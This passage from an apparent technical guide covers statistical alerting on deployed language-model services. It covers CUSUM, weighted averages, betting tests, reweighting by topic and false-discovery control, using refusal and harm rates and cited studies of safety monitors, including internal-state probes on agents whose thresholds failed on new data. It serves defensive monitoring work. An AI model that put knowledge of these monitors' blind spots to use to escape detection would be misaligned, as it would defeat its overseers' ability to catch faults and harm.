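where R is the share of those safe conversations that would set off the alarm. With 99 safe conversations and a permitted rate of 5%, the threshold may wrongly flag at most four. The extra term makes the rule slightly cautious, because a small sample might look better than the traffic that follows. On average over possible samples, the false alarm rate then stays at or below 5%, provided that the new conversations resemble the old ones. A stricter variant limits the risk for all but a chosen small share of possible samples, at the cost of a more cautious threshold.

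Schirmer and colleagues tried both on three kinds of material:

| Material | Source of the score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions to problems from MATH, a set of mathematics questions | A model trained to check each step | Flagged wrong solutions after about half the steps |
| FineHarm, single harmful or harmless exchanges | A small model trained on the same data | Caught nearly all harmful replies |
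| Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, in which people tried to provoke harm | Llama Guard, a general safety model | Caught fewer than 80% |

The false alarm rate stayed within its limit in all three. The simple threshold also raised alarms earlier than *e-valuators*, a more complex method that learns how the scores of good and bad sequences differ at each step. E-valuators sometimes caught more bad sequences, but one version exceeded the permitted false alarm rate at the strictest settings when tested on mathematics with one model.

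Comparing the last two rows of the table shows that careful calibration controlled the false alarm rate but could not make up for a score that separated harmful from harmless text poorly. Schirmer and colleagues found the same limit when they used the generating model's confidence in its own words, a signal that takes no extra computation. At a false alarm rate of about 30%, this signal caught about half of the wrong solutions, while the trained checker caught more than 90%.

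Reversing the guarantee to limit the share of harmful sequences missed also worked, but false alarms rose, particularly for Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems correctly. An operator can limit only one of these errors and has to accept whatever rate of the other the signal gives.

Even a well-controlled false-alarm rate can produce too many alarms. If the example service's 2,000 hourly replies belong to 400 conversations, a 5% rate would flag about 20 harmless conversations an hour. That is acceptable if each alarm only triggers a second automatic check, but not if each alarm ends the conversation or calls a person.

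Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, shows how such thresholds can fail on new data. Gao tested monitors that read the internal state of an agent, a model that uses tools to carry out tasks. One monitor ranked unsafe attempts above safe ones 92% of the time, but at a threshold meant for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Other thresholds, meant for 10% false alarms, gave 18.7–20.0% on the test cases. If those cases had resembled the earlier ones, chance would produce an excess this large less than once in 500 tries.

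Gao also calculates that if each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, ten checks have a 40% chance of at least one. Schirmer and colleagues avoid this increase by calibrating on whole conversations.

### Counting the cost of mistakes

Three standard deviations and 5% are conventions, and neither depends on what a mistake costs. Gao gives a formula that does:

net benefit = b × R₁ − c × R₀ − cost of monitoring

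R₁ is the share of real problems that set off the alarm, and b is the benefit of catching them. R₀ is the share of safe cases that set it off, and c is the harm from those false alarms. Normal hours far outnumber faulty ones, so b and c have to reflect how often each kind of hour occurs.

Suppose the example service has one filter fault a month, which raises refusals from 40 to 60 an hour until somebody notices. A false alarm takes half an hour of staff time, worth $50. The table gives the expected monthly cost of three thresholds in three cases. In the first, each hour of the fault costs $200 in lost business. In the second, each hour costs $2,000. In the third, each hour costs $200, but the alert also triggers an automatic rollback, which costs $2,000 whenever it was unnecessary.

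| Alert at | False alarms a month | Average hours to detect the fault | Fault costs $200 an hour | Fault costs $2,000 an hour | $200 an hour, with automatic rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 refusals | 19 | 1.2 | $1,200 | **$3,400** | $39,800 |
| 59 refusals | 1.9 | 1.8 | **$450** | $3,600 | $4,200 |
| 65 refusals | 0.1 | 3.7 | $740 | $7,300 | **$950** |

The best threshold depends on the harm and the response. A seriously harmful fault justifies the low threshold of 53. An automatic rollback needs a much higher one because each false alarm disrupts a working service. A service can use two thresholds, messaging staff at 59 and acting automatically at 65 or above.

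Staff who receive 19 false alarms a month will probably respond more slowly to a real one. The table omits this effect, which is hard to quantify, so the low threshold is likely to be worse than it looks. Gao did not measure the cost of human review or of blocking an agent either. Rough estimates can still help, because the best choice often stays the same despite large errors in them. Here, 59 is better than both alternatives whenever an hour of the fault is between roughly one and 30 times as bad as a false alarm.

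I would not use such a sum for the gravest outputs.

No one can honestly put a dollar figure on the harm of encouraging a suicide, and a guess of $10,000 or $10 million would determine the threshold. A fixed rule that one confirmed case triggers the alert is easier to defend.

### Testing a rule on past months

Before a rule can page anyone, the operator can run it over stored counts to see when it would have fired. velobot-wiki's *SLO Burn-Rate Alerting Playbook*, an unsigned online guide, suggests replaying the last 30 to 90 days, then sending alerts for a week without paging anyone, and adjusting the minimum traffic before going live. The advice is sensible, but the guide is weak evidence that it works.

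Replaying past data through an alert rule quickly shows whether the rule is bad. On the example service, the two-standard-deviation limit of 53 refusals per hour would trigger about 58 alerts over 90 normal days. If staff check those hours and find nothing wrong, they can reject the rule before it causes any false alarms.

It takes much longer to show that a rule is good. Over the same 90 days, a limit with one false alarm in 740 hours would fire about three times and one with a false alarm in 380 hours about six times, and chance could easily reverse the order. Gao gives the number of independent normal cases, m, needed to set a limit at the highest value seen and be 95% confident that no more than a share α of future cases will exceed it:

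m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

A team that sets the threshold at the highest value seen in normal operation needs 59 normal cases to be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is at most 5%. To be equally confident of averaging no more than one false alarm in 740 hours, it needs about 2,215 hours of normal data, or 92 days, and more if busy hours tend to follow one another.

The replay has to use only what the operator would have known at the time. If the baseline for 3 March includes data from later in March, the rule will look better than it would have performed on the day. For the same reason, the operator should choose the threshold on some months and test it on others. Gao fixed the thresholds before looking at the test cases, which revealed the near-doubling of false alarms.

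Past months may contain no serious fault, so the operator also has to simulate some. It can take the logs of a normal week, mark a random 1% of allowed requests as refused, and count how often the alert fires. For the example service, this would raise refusals to about 60 an hour, and an alert with a limit of 59 should fire in about 57% of hours. Adding the same number of refusals only to requests in one language or from one customer is a harder test, and closer to how the routing fault at Anthropic affected its users.

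## How quickly can a change be detected?

An hourly limit checks each hour separately. If a filter fault pushes the example service from 40 refusals an hour to 100, the next full hour goes far over the limit and the alert fires. If refusals rise slowly to only 45 an hour, an alert set at 61 takes 80 hours to fire on average, because almost every hour still looks normal. Over three days, the slow increase would add 360 refusals to the usual 2,880, nearly seven times the standard deviation of a three-day total, but an hourly limit doesn't combine the hours. A daily count would reveal the slow increase, but staff wouldn't learn of a sudden jump until the end of the day.

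### Delay against false alarms

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, judge a detection rule by two averages. The *average run length* is the expected time until a false alarm when nothing has changed. The second is the average detection delay under the least favourable history before the change. A higher threshold lengthens both. One rule is better than another only if it has a shorter delay at the same average run length, or fewer false alarms at the same delay.

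The usual limit of three standard deviations is meant to give an average run length of about 741 hours, or one month. A rule with that average and a constant hourly chance of a false alarm would still fire by mistake in about one week in five. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) proves that, for one family of rules with a threshold of A, the chance of a false alarm within m steps is at most m/A. With a threshold of 741, the chance of a false alarm within a week (168 hourly steps) is at most 23%.

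### Page's cumulative sum

The British statistician E. S. Page published the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, in 1954. The operator chooses the normal rate and a raised rate that it wants to detect quickly. For a rise from 2% to 3% in the example service, the software does the following every hour:

1. Count the hour's refusals and subtract 49.3.
2. Add the result to a running total.
3. If the total is below zero, set it to zero.
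4. If the total is 16 or more, raise the alert.

Suppose a fault begins at 13:00 and raises the average from 40 refusals an hour to 60:

| Hour ending | Refusals | Minus 49.3 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 38 | −11.3 | 0 |
| 11:00 | 44 | −5.3 | 0 |
| 12:00 | 53 | +3.7 | 3.7 |
| 13:00 | 41 | −8.3 | 0 |
| 14:00 | 57 | +7.7 | 7.7 |
| 15:00 | 55 | +5.7 | 13.4 |
| 16:00 | 60 | +10.7 | **24.1: alert** |

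No single hour reached 61, so the hourly alert would not have fired. This example favours CUSUM, because the hourly count would stay below 61 for three such hours in a row only about one time in seven. The CUSUM total also gives an estimate of when the fault began. It was last zero at 13:00, so staff should look for a change to a model, prompt or filter around then.

Without the floor at zero, the total would fall by about 9.3 in each normal hour. After one normal day it would be near −224, and the same fault would take about 21 hours just to bring it back to zero.

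The number 49.3 comes from comparing how well the two rates explain an hour with x refusals in n replies. The *log-likelihood ratio* is

x × ln(p₁/p₀) + (n − x) × ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

where p₀ is the normal rate and p₁ the raised one. With 2,000 replies and rates of 2% and 3%, this comes to 0.416x − 20.5. It is zero when x is 49.3, so an hour with more refusals than that is evidence for the raised rate. Dividing by 0.416 converts the evidence into refusals, which are easier to read on a chart.

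Shin and colleagues prove that, under normal conditions, the expected value of their detector when a rule stops can't exceed the expected number of hours until then. A rule that stops when the detector reaches 741 must therefore run for at least 741 hours on average. CUSUM works with logarithms, so its threshold is ln 741, or about 6.6. Dividing that by 0.416 gives about 16 refusals.

Shin and colleagues warn that this threshold can be very conservative for CUSUM. For the example service, adding up the binomial probabilities shows that it would produce a false alarm about every 4,500 hours, or six months. A threshold of 12 would produce one about every 900 hours and shorten the average delay in detecting a rise to 60 refusals from 2.2 hours to 1.8, but the operator would be relying on the calculation rather than the theorem for the false alarm rate.

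When both rates are known, CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case average delay for its average run length. Lorden's *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* (1971) began this line of theory by proposing simple rules that come close to the optimum in the long run. But an operator rarely knows how large the next fault will be. The table compares the hourly alert with two versions of CUSUM, one built for a rise to 3% and the other for a rise to 2.5%. The second version subtracts 44.8 and fires at 29. The delays are approximate averages and assume that each total starts at zero.

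| Refusals an hour | Hourly alert at 61 | CUSUM for 3% | CUSUM for 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (false alarm) | 900 hours | 4,500 hours | 3,700 hours |
| 45 | 80 hours | 100 hours | 28 hours |
| 50 | 14 hours | 10 hours | 6 hours |
| 60 | 2.1 hours | 2.2 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 100 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |

CUSUM detects a rise to 60 no faster than the hourly alert, though it raises far fewer false alarms. It is faster for smaller rises, but only if the operator builds it to detect them. The version built for 2.5% takes about 20 minutes longer to detect a rise to 60 but detects a rise to 45 more than two days sooner, so it is the better choice here unless those 20 minutes matter a great deal.

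CUSUM can also detect a fall in refusals, such as the drop from 40 an hour to 32 when the model answers half of all harmful requests. Each hour, a CUSUM built for this drop adds 35.9 minus the number of refusals to a running total, and it raises an alert when the total reaches 29. It would detect the drop after about eight hours.

### Weighted averages

An *exponentially weighted moving average* is another way to carry evidence forward. It mixes the latest count with the previous average:

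new average = λ × latest count + (1 − λ) × previous average

An exponentially weighted moving average with λ at 0.25 gives the latest hour a weight of 25%, the hour before it about 19%, and older hours progressively less. Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, compared this method with limits on single observations, setting both to give one false alarm in 500 observations. The weighted average detected a shift of one standard deviation after a mean of 10.9 observations, compared with 54.6 for the single-observation limit. Both detected a shift of three standard deviations after just over two.

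This fits the results for the example service, where one standard deviation is 6.3 refusals. A rise to 60 refusals is a shift of more than three standard deviations, so using counts from earlier hours hardly helps.

Lucas and Saccucci found little practical difference between weighted averages and CUSUM, and advised operators to keep whichever they already use. But a weighted average has some inertia, so after a few unusually quiet hours it has to climb back before it can signal a rise. CUSUM avoids this problem because it can't fall below zero.

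They also suggest two improvements that suit a language-model service. To catch large jumps, an operator can add a high limit for single observations, at 4 to 4.5 standard deviations (65 to 68 refusals for the example service). After a repair, the software can restart the statistic partway to its threshold, because the repair may have failed. In a worked example with the process already off target, a weighted average that started halfway signalled at the third observation instead of the sixth.

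### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

Many standard tests assume that someone collects a fixed amount of data and tests it once. Suppose staff test every evening for ten days whether a new model version's refusal rate since launch differs from 2%, using a test with a 5% chance of a false positive. If the true rate is still 2%, a single test on the tenth day would give a false positive 5% of the time. Testing all the data so far every evening would give at least one false positive about 19% of the time by the tenth day, and the chance keeps rising as long as the staff keep testing.

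Gao's calculation showed that errors build up even faster when every check uses new data. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) keeps the total chance of a wrong guarantee below 5% by splitting the 5% across 100 guarantees, but each guarantee must then meet a far stricter standard.

CUSUM avoids the problem because its threshold already accounts for hourly checks. It guarantees only an average time between false alarms, so it will still raise one eventually. Some operators may want to limit the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm, for instance if an alert automatically withdraws a model.

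### Tests built as a bet

A betting test can give that guarantee. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the service is doing worse than its limit allows. Dubey and Huo update the gambler's wealth E after each result:

new E = E × (1 + λ × (M − b))

Here M is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, b is the highest failure rate the operator allows, and λ is the size of the bet. Suppose the example service may answer at most 10% of harmful requests, and λ is 2. Each answered request multiplies the wealth by 2.8, and each refused one multiplies it by 0.8. If the true rate is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the bet is fair.

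By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair or losing bets has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. An alert set to go off at $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often staff check it.

Suppose the model begins to answer half of all harmful requests, and the next six are refused, answered, answered, refused, answered and answered. After each request in turn, the wealth is $0.80, $2.24, $6.27, $5.02, $14.05 and $39.34, so the alert fires at the sixth request. At 20 harmful requests an hour, six requests take less than 20 minutes.

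The alert is slower after a long quiet period because the gambler loses money while the refusal rate is normal. In a normal hour with two answers and 18 refusals, the gambler's wealth falls from $1 to about 14 cents. After a normal day, it is so close to zero that the same fault would usually take about six hours to trigger the alert. Dubey and Huo reduce this delay by dividing the money among gamblers who start at different times and remember different amounts of history.

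CUSUM can also be understood as betting. A new gambler starts with $1 every hour, and the running total tracks the richest gambler's money. Losses during quiet hours don't carry over to gamblers who start later, so the delay doesn't grow with the age of the service. Shin and colleagues note that under a stronger guarantee, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a fixed limit, the delay typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

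### A comparison with CUSUM

Dubey and Huo tested both approaches on simulated results from a question-answering service. The service returned a set of possible answers, and a miss meant the set left out the right one. The normal miss rate was 10%. They gave the true new miss rate to CUSUM and a closely related method, but not to their own monitor.

| Result | Betting monitor | CUSUM and its relative |
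|---|---|---|
| Detected a rise to 12.3% within 5,000 questions | 60% | 92–94% |
| Detected a rise to 14.6% or more | 99% | 98–99% |
| Raised a false alarm within 20,000 questions | 3.6% | 19–27% |

The false alarms in the last row make CUSUM look worse than it should. The researchers set its threshold to keep false alarms near 5% over 5,000 questions, then ran it for four times as long. CUSUM limits the rate of false alarms, so a longer run should produce more of them. The result is still a useful warning for anyone who tunes a threshold on one month of data and leaves it running for a year.

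The default version of Dubey and Huo's betting test, which divides the money among several betting strategies, detected 76% of the rises to 12.3%, closer to CUSUM's rate but still below it. For refusals, where a false alarm every few months is tolerable and a small rise matters, CUSUM seems the better choice. A betting test makes more sense for an alert that triggers a drastic response.

### What the guarantees assume

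The CUSUM guarantee depends on a correct baseline. If the example service's normal refusal rate were 2.1% instead of 2%, false alarms would come about every 800 hours instead of every 4,500. A wrong baseline also affects an hourly limit, but CUSUM is especially sensitive because it adds up small errors.

The calculation also treats replies as independent. Xie points out that a deployed model's interactions depend on one another, because users adapt to earlier replies and tools create feedback loops. If this dependence raised the standard deviation from 6.3 to 9 refusals an hour, the same CUSUM would raise a false alarm about once a week.

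Betting tests require only that the expected failure rate stays within the limit given everything that has happened so far. A failure rate that is within the limit on average over a day but exceeds it on busy evenings violates this condition. The results don't have to be independent or follow a known distribution.

Shin and colleagues applied their detector to the points margins of an American basketball team, the Cleveland Cavaliers. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points and that the team's normal average was −1 or lower. With a threshold that guaranteed an average of at least 1,000 games between false alarms, the detector signalled an improvement in early 2015, during LeBron James's first season back with the team. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), such detectors were the first with a proven average run length for many problems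 of this kind.

The operator must also fix the limit and the bet before each result arrives. In one of Dubey and Huo's simulations, a monitor that set its limit after each result raised false alarms in 15% of runs, three times the allowed rate. Staff who loosen or tighten a limit after seeing an hour of unusual results can cause a similar problem.

### Joining human and machine labels

Human labels are usually too few for any of these rules to work quickly. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combined them with machine labels. At every step their monitor received one item with a human label and 15 without, and another model labelled all 16. It then estimated the failure rate as

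η × (average machine label on the 15 items) + (human label − η × machine label on the same item)

The term in the second pair of brackets corrects the machine's bias. If the machine is too harsh, it overstates failures on the 15 items, but the correction subtracts the same amount on average. The weight η sets how much the estimate relies on the machine, and the monitor adjusts it using earlier data. When η is zero, the estimate uses only the human label.

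The monitor averages these estimates from the start of deployment and computes a lower bound on the true average that is valid at every step. It raises an alert when this lower bound exceeds an upper bound on the pre-deployment failure rate by more than a tolerance. The default settings allow up to a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, which is high for an alert that might take a model offline. In a test with no harmful change and a 15% target for errors in the lower bound, the false alarm rate stayed below 15% throughout.

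In the main language-model test, a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, answered exam and common-sense questions. From step 200, the researchers introduced questions that a larger model had also failed. The true average failure rate crossed the permitted limit at step 280. The monitor that combined human and machine labels raised an alert at about step 500, and a monitor with only human labels did so at about step 530. The machine labels therefore cut the delay from about 250 steps to about 220.

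A better labelling model helped more. With GPT-4.1 as the labeller, the alarm came at step 450 on average, compared with 509 for a small Qwen model. If the example service's staff labelled one reply an hour, the alarm would come about a week after the average crossed the limit, even with GPT-4.1. Zhang and colleagues' method is better suited to checking slow changes in quality than to catching a broken filter.

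Averaging over all steps since deployment also makes the monitor slower to detect a change as the service gets older. In the test, the average took 80 steps to cross the limit after 200 good steps. If the same jump in failures came after 2,000 good steps, the average would take about 800 steps to cross. An operator could restart the average every month, but would then have to divide the false alarm budget among the restarts.

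### Thresholds that failed on other models

In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (November 2026), Şenol had three models track budgets, stock and similar records through 100-turn conversations. With the full conversation in view, their accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within roughly 20 turns. The decline began at the first turn, so an alert on a single conversation would have had no normal period from which to set a baseline.

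Signals that can be computed without knowing the correct answer also failed to give a reliable warning. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, the similarity between its repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98, because the answers were consistently based on the same wrong version of the records.

Şenol then prevented this collapse by giving the models a correct summary of the records at every turn, and tested whether monitors could detect planned changes in difficulty. Şenol applied rules from work on GPT-4o-mini unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. A CUSUM on accuracy caught 6 of 18 changes on Llama and 1 of 18 on Gemma within 33 turns. A rule based on logical coherence fired in 11 of the 18 Llama conversations with a change and 6 of the 12 without one. On Gemma, it fired in 16 of 18 with a change and 3 of 12 without.

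The CUSUM failed partly because its design prevented it from raising an alarm before turn 40, and some of the changes came at turn 34. Şenol later tested a version without this restriction, again with thresholds set on GPT-4o-mini. On that model, it caught changes in 13 of 18 conversations and raised no false alarms in 12. On Llama, with the same thresholds, it caught 14 of 18 but raised 3 false alarms in 12.

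Şenol measured accuracy rather than refusals, and on older models. Even so, the result is another reason to reset thresholds when the model changes.

The study also explains why one conversation is such a weak basis for an alert. To detect a fall in accuracy from p₀ to p₁ using n independent answers, the fall must be at least

(1.64 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / √n

for a single check with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection. Starting from 80% accuracy, the last 20 answers in one conversation can reveal a fall of about 24 percentage points. Pooling six conversations reduces this to 10 points, and pooling 18 reduces it to 5. Şenol's simulated detectors, which had to check repeatedly, needed falls of about 50, 20 and 10 points.

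A change can be detected within a single reply when the signal is strong and every word supplies new data. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applied a CUSUM with learned scores to the words of a reply as the model wrote them. When the CUSUM caught invented content, it did so 11–13 tokens after the content began, compared with 31 for a simpler method at the same false alarm rate.

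### How traffic limits speed

Pooling helps because a rule needs a certain amount of evidence to detect a change, and each reply adds a little. If a smaller service sends 100 replies an hour and its refusal rate also rises from 2% to 3%, it refuses three requests an hour instead of two.

| | 2,000 replies an hour | 100 replies an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals an hour, before and after | 40 and 60 | 2 and 3 |
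| Hourly alert fires at | 61 | 8 |
| Average delay, hourly alert | 2.1 hours | 94 hours |
| CUSUM subtracts each hour | 49.3 | 2.47 |
| Average delay, CUSUM | 2.2 hours | 28 hours |

For the smaller service, CUSUM detects the change more than two and a half days sooner, but still takes over a day. No threshold can remove this delay without causing more false alarms. The smaller service's best chance of detecting a change sooner is to collect more evidence, for example by running a probe set.

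The size of the change matters even more than the volume. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026), which uses CUSUM to detect when a company that hosts models starts giving worse answers, notes that the detection delay grows as 1/Δ², where Δ is the size of the change. A change half as large therefore takes about four times as long to detect. On the smaller service, if the rate rose to 2.5% instead of 3%, a CUSUM built for that rise would take about 100 hours to detect it.

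More frequent checks speed up detection only when evidence builds up quickly. If the example service updated its CUSUM every minute, with a threshold that kept false alarms equally rare, it would take about half an hour to detect a jump to 100 refusals per hour. Detecting a rise to 60 per hour would still take about two hours, because the evidence takes roughly that long to build up.

Toxic replies are so rare that even a busy service is slow to detect a modest rise. If the example service's toxic replies rose from 0.2 an hour to 0.5, an alert set to fire at three in an hour would take about 70 hours to do so. A CUSUM designed for this change would take about 40 hours.

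An alert on one segment of traffic is slower than a service-wide alert to detect a change that affects all traffic, but it can be faster to detect a change confined to that segment. Suppose 100 of the example service's 2,000 hourly replies are in Swahili. If the refusal rate rose from 2% to 3% everywhere, the change would show up in the total within a few hours, but the Swahili CUSUM would take more than a day to detect it. If a fault instead made the model refuse 10% of Swahili requests only, total refusals would rise to just 48 an hour, and the main hourly alert would take about 27 hours to fire. Swahili refusals would rise from two an hour to ten, enough to trigger the segment's own hourly alert in about four hours out of five.

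## Why do alerts fire when nothing is wrong, and what reduces this?

Each segment alert an operator adds can cause more false alarms. Chance and detector errors cause some of them. Many more come from ordinary events, such as a new customer or a script stuck in a loop, and staff can often prevent these false alarms without raising the threshold.

In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic questioned staff at security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks. The staff put most of their "false positives" down to *benign triggers*, true alarms with a legitimate explanation. A refusal alert during a surge of medical questions is similar, because the number of refusals did rise even though the model did not change.

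### When the mix of requests changes

Suppose the example service refuses 1% of coding requests and 11% of medical ones. Normally 90% of its requests concern coding. One afternoon a clinic starts using the service, and the medical share doubles.

| | Coding refusals | Medical refusals | All refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal hour | 18 of 1,800 | 22 of 200 | 40 of 2,000 (2%) |
| With the clinic | 16 of 1,600 | 44 of 400 | 60 of 2,000 (3%) |

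An alert set at 59 refusals fires, although the service treats each kind of request exactly as before.

The remedy is to reweight the rates to a standard mix. The software computes each topic's refusal rate, multiplies it by that topic's usual share of traffic, and adds the results:

reweighted rate = 0.9 × (16/1,600) + 0.1 × (44/400) = 0.02

The reweighted rate stays at 2%, so the alert does not fire. Reweighting can also reveal a fault. If the medical share fell to 1% while coding refusals doubled to 2%, the overall rate would look normal at 2.1%, but the reweighted rate would be 2.9%.

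A small segment with a large weight makes the reweighted rate noisy. If only 20 medical requests arrive in an hour, each refusal moves the rate by half a percentage point. Using a longer window or merging the segment with a similar one reduces this noise, as it does in quiet hours.

Language is another way to divide traffic, because one model's refusal rate can differ between languages, as in *HealMed*. For a provider, dividing it by customer may matter most. *ServeGen* (2025) analysed traffic at Alibaba Cloud, where 29 of one model's 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests. The largest clients' requests stayed fairly stable in length and burstiness, but changes in their volume explained much of the change in the whole workload. *ServeGen* did not measure refusals, but if each large client also has a steady refusal rate, reweighting by client would remove many false alarms.

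The standard mix goes out of date. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that the set of active models and the ways customers called them shifted over the year. An operator who updates the mix's weights should recalculate past months with the new weights, or the chart will show a jump on the day of the update.

Reweighting cannot correct for a change within a topic. If medical users move from questions about hay fever to questions about overdoses, the medical refusal rate will rise even though the model is the same. A probe set helps because its requests stay fixed. If the probe results are steady while live refusals climb, users' requests have probably changed.

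### Daily cycles and news

*It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from January to September 2025, excluding business accounts. On desktop computers, work and careers was the top topic between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. Programming was more common than games on weekdays and less common at weekends, and questions about religion and philosophy rose in rank at night. The paper reports topic ranks but not refusal rates, so it shows that the mix of topics changes by the hour but not how much this would change refusal rates.

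Suppose the example service refuses 1.5% of requests during the working day and 2.5% in the evening. A single threshold of 59 refusals per hour would trigger the alert in about one normal evening hour in nine. During the day, a fault would have to nearly double the expected 30 refusals per hour to trigger it.

A separate baseline for each of the 168 hours in a week would prevent false alerts caused by the weekly cycle, but it needs a lot of history. After four weeks, each baseline is based on only four past hours and is typically wrong by about three refusals, which is enough to make a CUSUM unreliable. Grouping the hours into a few blocks, such as weekday evenings, gives steadier baselines. Reweighting by topic may remove much of the cycle anyway.

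Operators can plan for some changes in what users ask about, such as the increase in Copilot conversations about relationships around Valentine's Day, but they can't predict news events. If a poisoning makes the news, thousands of people may ask how the poison works, and refusals may rise even though the model has not changed. Staff should still read some of those refusals, because many of those users may have asked a legitimate question and got no answer.

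### Repeated requests and tests

Resending a refused request inflates the refusal rate per reply, so a customer's script that resends one every minute can set off the example service's alert every hour until somebody stops the script.

The software can prevent this by counting identical requests from one account only once per hour, in both the refusals and the total. To recognize repeats, it can store a hash of each request instead of the text. A hash is a short code computed from the text, and identical texts always have the same hash.

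Users also repeat refused requests. In one group of GPT-3.5 Turbo conversations that Kireyev studied, 41% of the messages users sent after a refusal were empty, which made the model try again. The share was at most 5.5% in every other group. Of the non-empty messages in that first group, 78% retried or escalated the refused request. The software should therefore treat an empty message as a repeat of the previous request.

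Hashes miss reworded requests, so an operator may also cap the refusals one account can add to the hourly count, for example at three. A cap suits a public chatbot with thousands of small users. On traffic like Alibaba's, it would discard most refusals from the large clients that matter most, so each of them should have its own alert instead.

Red-team tests by staff or contractors look like attacks in the logs. At the example service's usual rates, a session of 150 harmful requests would add about 135 refusals. Testers should use dedicated accounts that the software excludes from the live counts. If the software instead excluded requests by their wording, such as any that contain "red team test", an attacker could avoid being counted by typing the same words.

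### Counts that vary more than chance allows

Similar requests tend to arrive together. *FineServe* (2026) studied traffic to many models and found that the busiest 5% of seconds carried nearly 9.5% of the requests, even in the least bursty group. If one customer submits a batch of borderline requests, the refusals also arrive together. The hourly count then varies more than the binomial formula predicts, a problem called *overdispersion*.

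In Kireyev's data, accounting for users who appeared repeatedly made one estimate's standard error 6.55 times as large. The estimate was therefore only about as precise as one from a forty-third as many unrelated conversations.

The statistician David Laney published a correction in 2002, the P′ chart, which widens the limits by the amount of extra variation in the data. *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* sets out the steps:

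1. For each period i, calculate how many binomial standard deviations its rate pᵢ lies from the average rate p̄: zᵢ = (pᵢ − p̄)/σᵢ.
2. Take the absolute difference between each z and the one before.
3. Average these differences and divide by 1.128. The result, σ_z, is about 1 if only chance is at work.
4. Set the limits at p̄ ± 3 × σᵢ × σ_z.

The chapter applies this to 20 weeks of data from emergency departments in Britain's National Health Service. About 280,000 patients attended each week, and on average staff saw 95.3% of them within four hours. With so many patients, the binomial limits are only 0.12 percentage points from the average, and 16 of the 20 weeks fall outside them. For these data σ_z is about 10.6, which moves the limits to 1.3 points from the average, and all 20 weeks fall inside them.

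If the example service's hourly standard deviation were 9 refusals instead of 6.3, σ_z would be about 1.4 and the upper limit would rise from 59 to 67. That would stop most of the false alarms, but operators would usually miss a real rise to 60 refusals an hour. They should first remove the effects of repeats and changes in the request mix, then widen the limits only for the variation that remains. Because σ_z is estimated from differences between neighbouring periods, it misses most of a slow daily cycle, which needs its own baseline.

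### Many alerts at once

Suppose the operator checks 50 segments every hour with the three-standard-deviation rule. At 0.135% per check, the expected number of false alarms is

50 × 24 × 0.00135 ≈ 1.6 a day

The true number of false alarms would probably be higher, because the normal approximation is inaccurate for small counts. If each segment had 40 replies an hour, the rule would fire at four refusals, and the exact binomial calculation gives about ten false alarms a day.

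One way to reduce false alarms is to set a stricter limit for every segment. To keep the total at one false alarm a month, each segment could have only one false alarm in about 37,000 hours, which requires a limit of roughly four standard deviations. The stricter limit also makes real faults in a single segment harder to catch.

Another way to reduce false alerts is to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alerts that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this for a batch of tests. For each segment, the software calculates a p-value, the chance of a count at least this high if nothing has changed, and ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. For 50 segments and a permitted share of 10%, it compares the smallest with 0.002, the second with 0.004, the third with 0.006 and so on. It finds the last p-value that is no higher than its threshold and raises alerts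 for that segment and all those ranked before it.

If the p-values are 0.0004, 0.0011, 0.005 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.1, the first three segments trigger alerts, whereas the fixed rule would have flagged only two.

This works well during a fault that affects several segments, but badly when nothing is wrong. Every alert is then false, so a 10% limit allows false alarms in up to one hour in ten, which is more than two hours a day and no better than the fixed rule.

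Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021), in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series*, address the problem across time. Existing methods for a continuous stream spend part of a budget on each test and earn some back with each alert. If no alert comes for a long while, the budget runs down, the threshold shrinks towards zero, and even a severe fault may not set off an alert. Rebjock and colleagues prevent this by gradually forgetting the past. They keep

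(sum of past thresholds, discounted) / (number of past alerts, discounted + η) ≤ α

where α is the permitted share of false alerts and η is a small constant. Each step back in time multiplies the weight by δ, a number just below 1. In a long quiet period, a constant threshold of α × η × (1 − δ) satisfies the rule, so the threshold never has to fall to zero.

The false alarm rate depends heavily on δ. With 1,200 tests a day, α at 10% and η at 1, a δ of 0.99 gives a quiet-period threshold of 0.001 and about 1.2 false alarms a day. Raising δ to 0.9999 reduces this to about one every 83 days, but a segment must then exceed its baseline by about 4.3 standard deviations to trigger an alert. The threshold can relax after an alert, which helps when a fault spreads from one segment to the next. Rare faults are still hard to find with this method. In the researchers' simulations, the standard methods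 detected hardly any anomalies when these were very rare.

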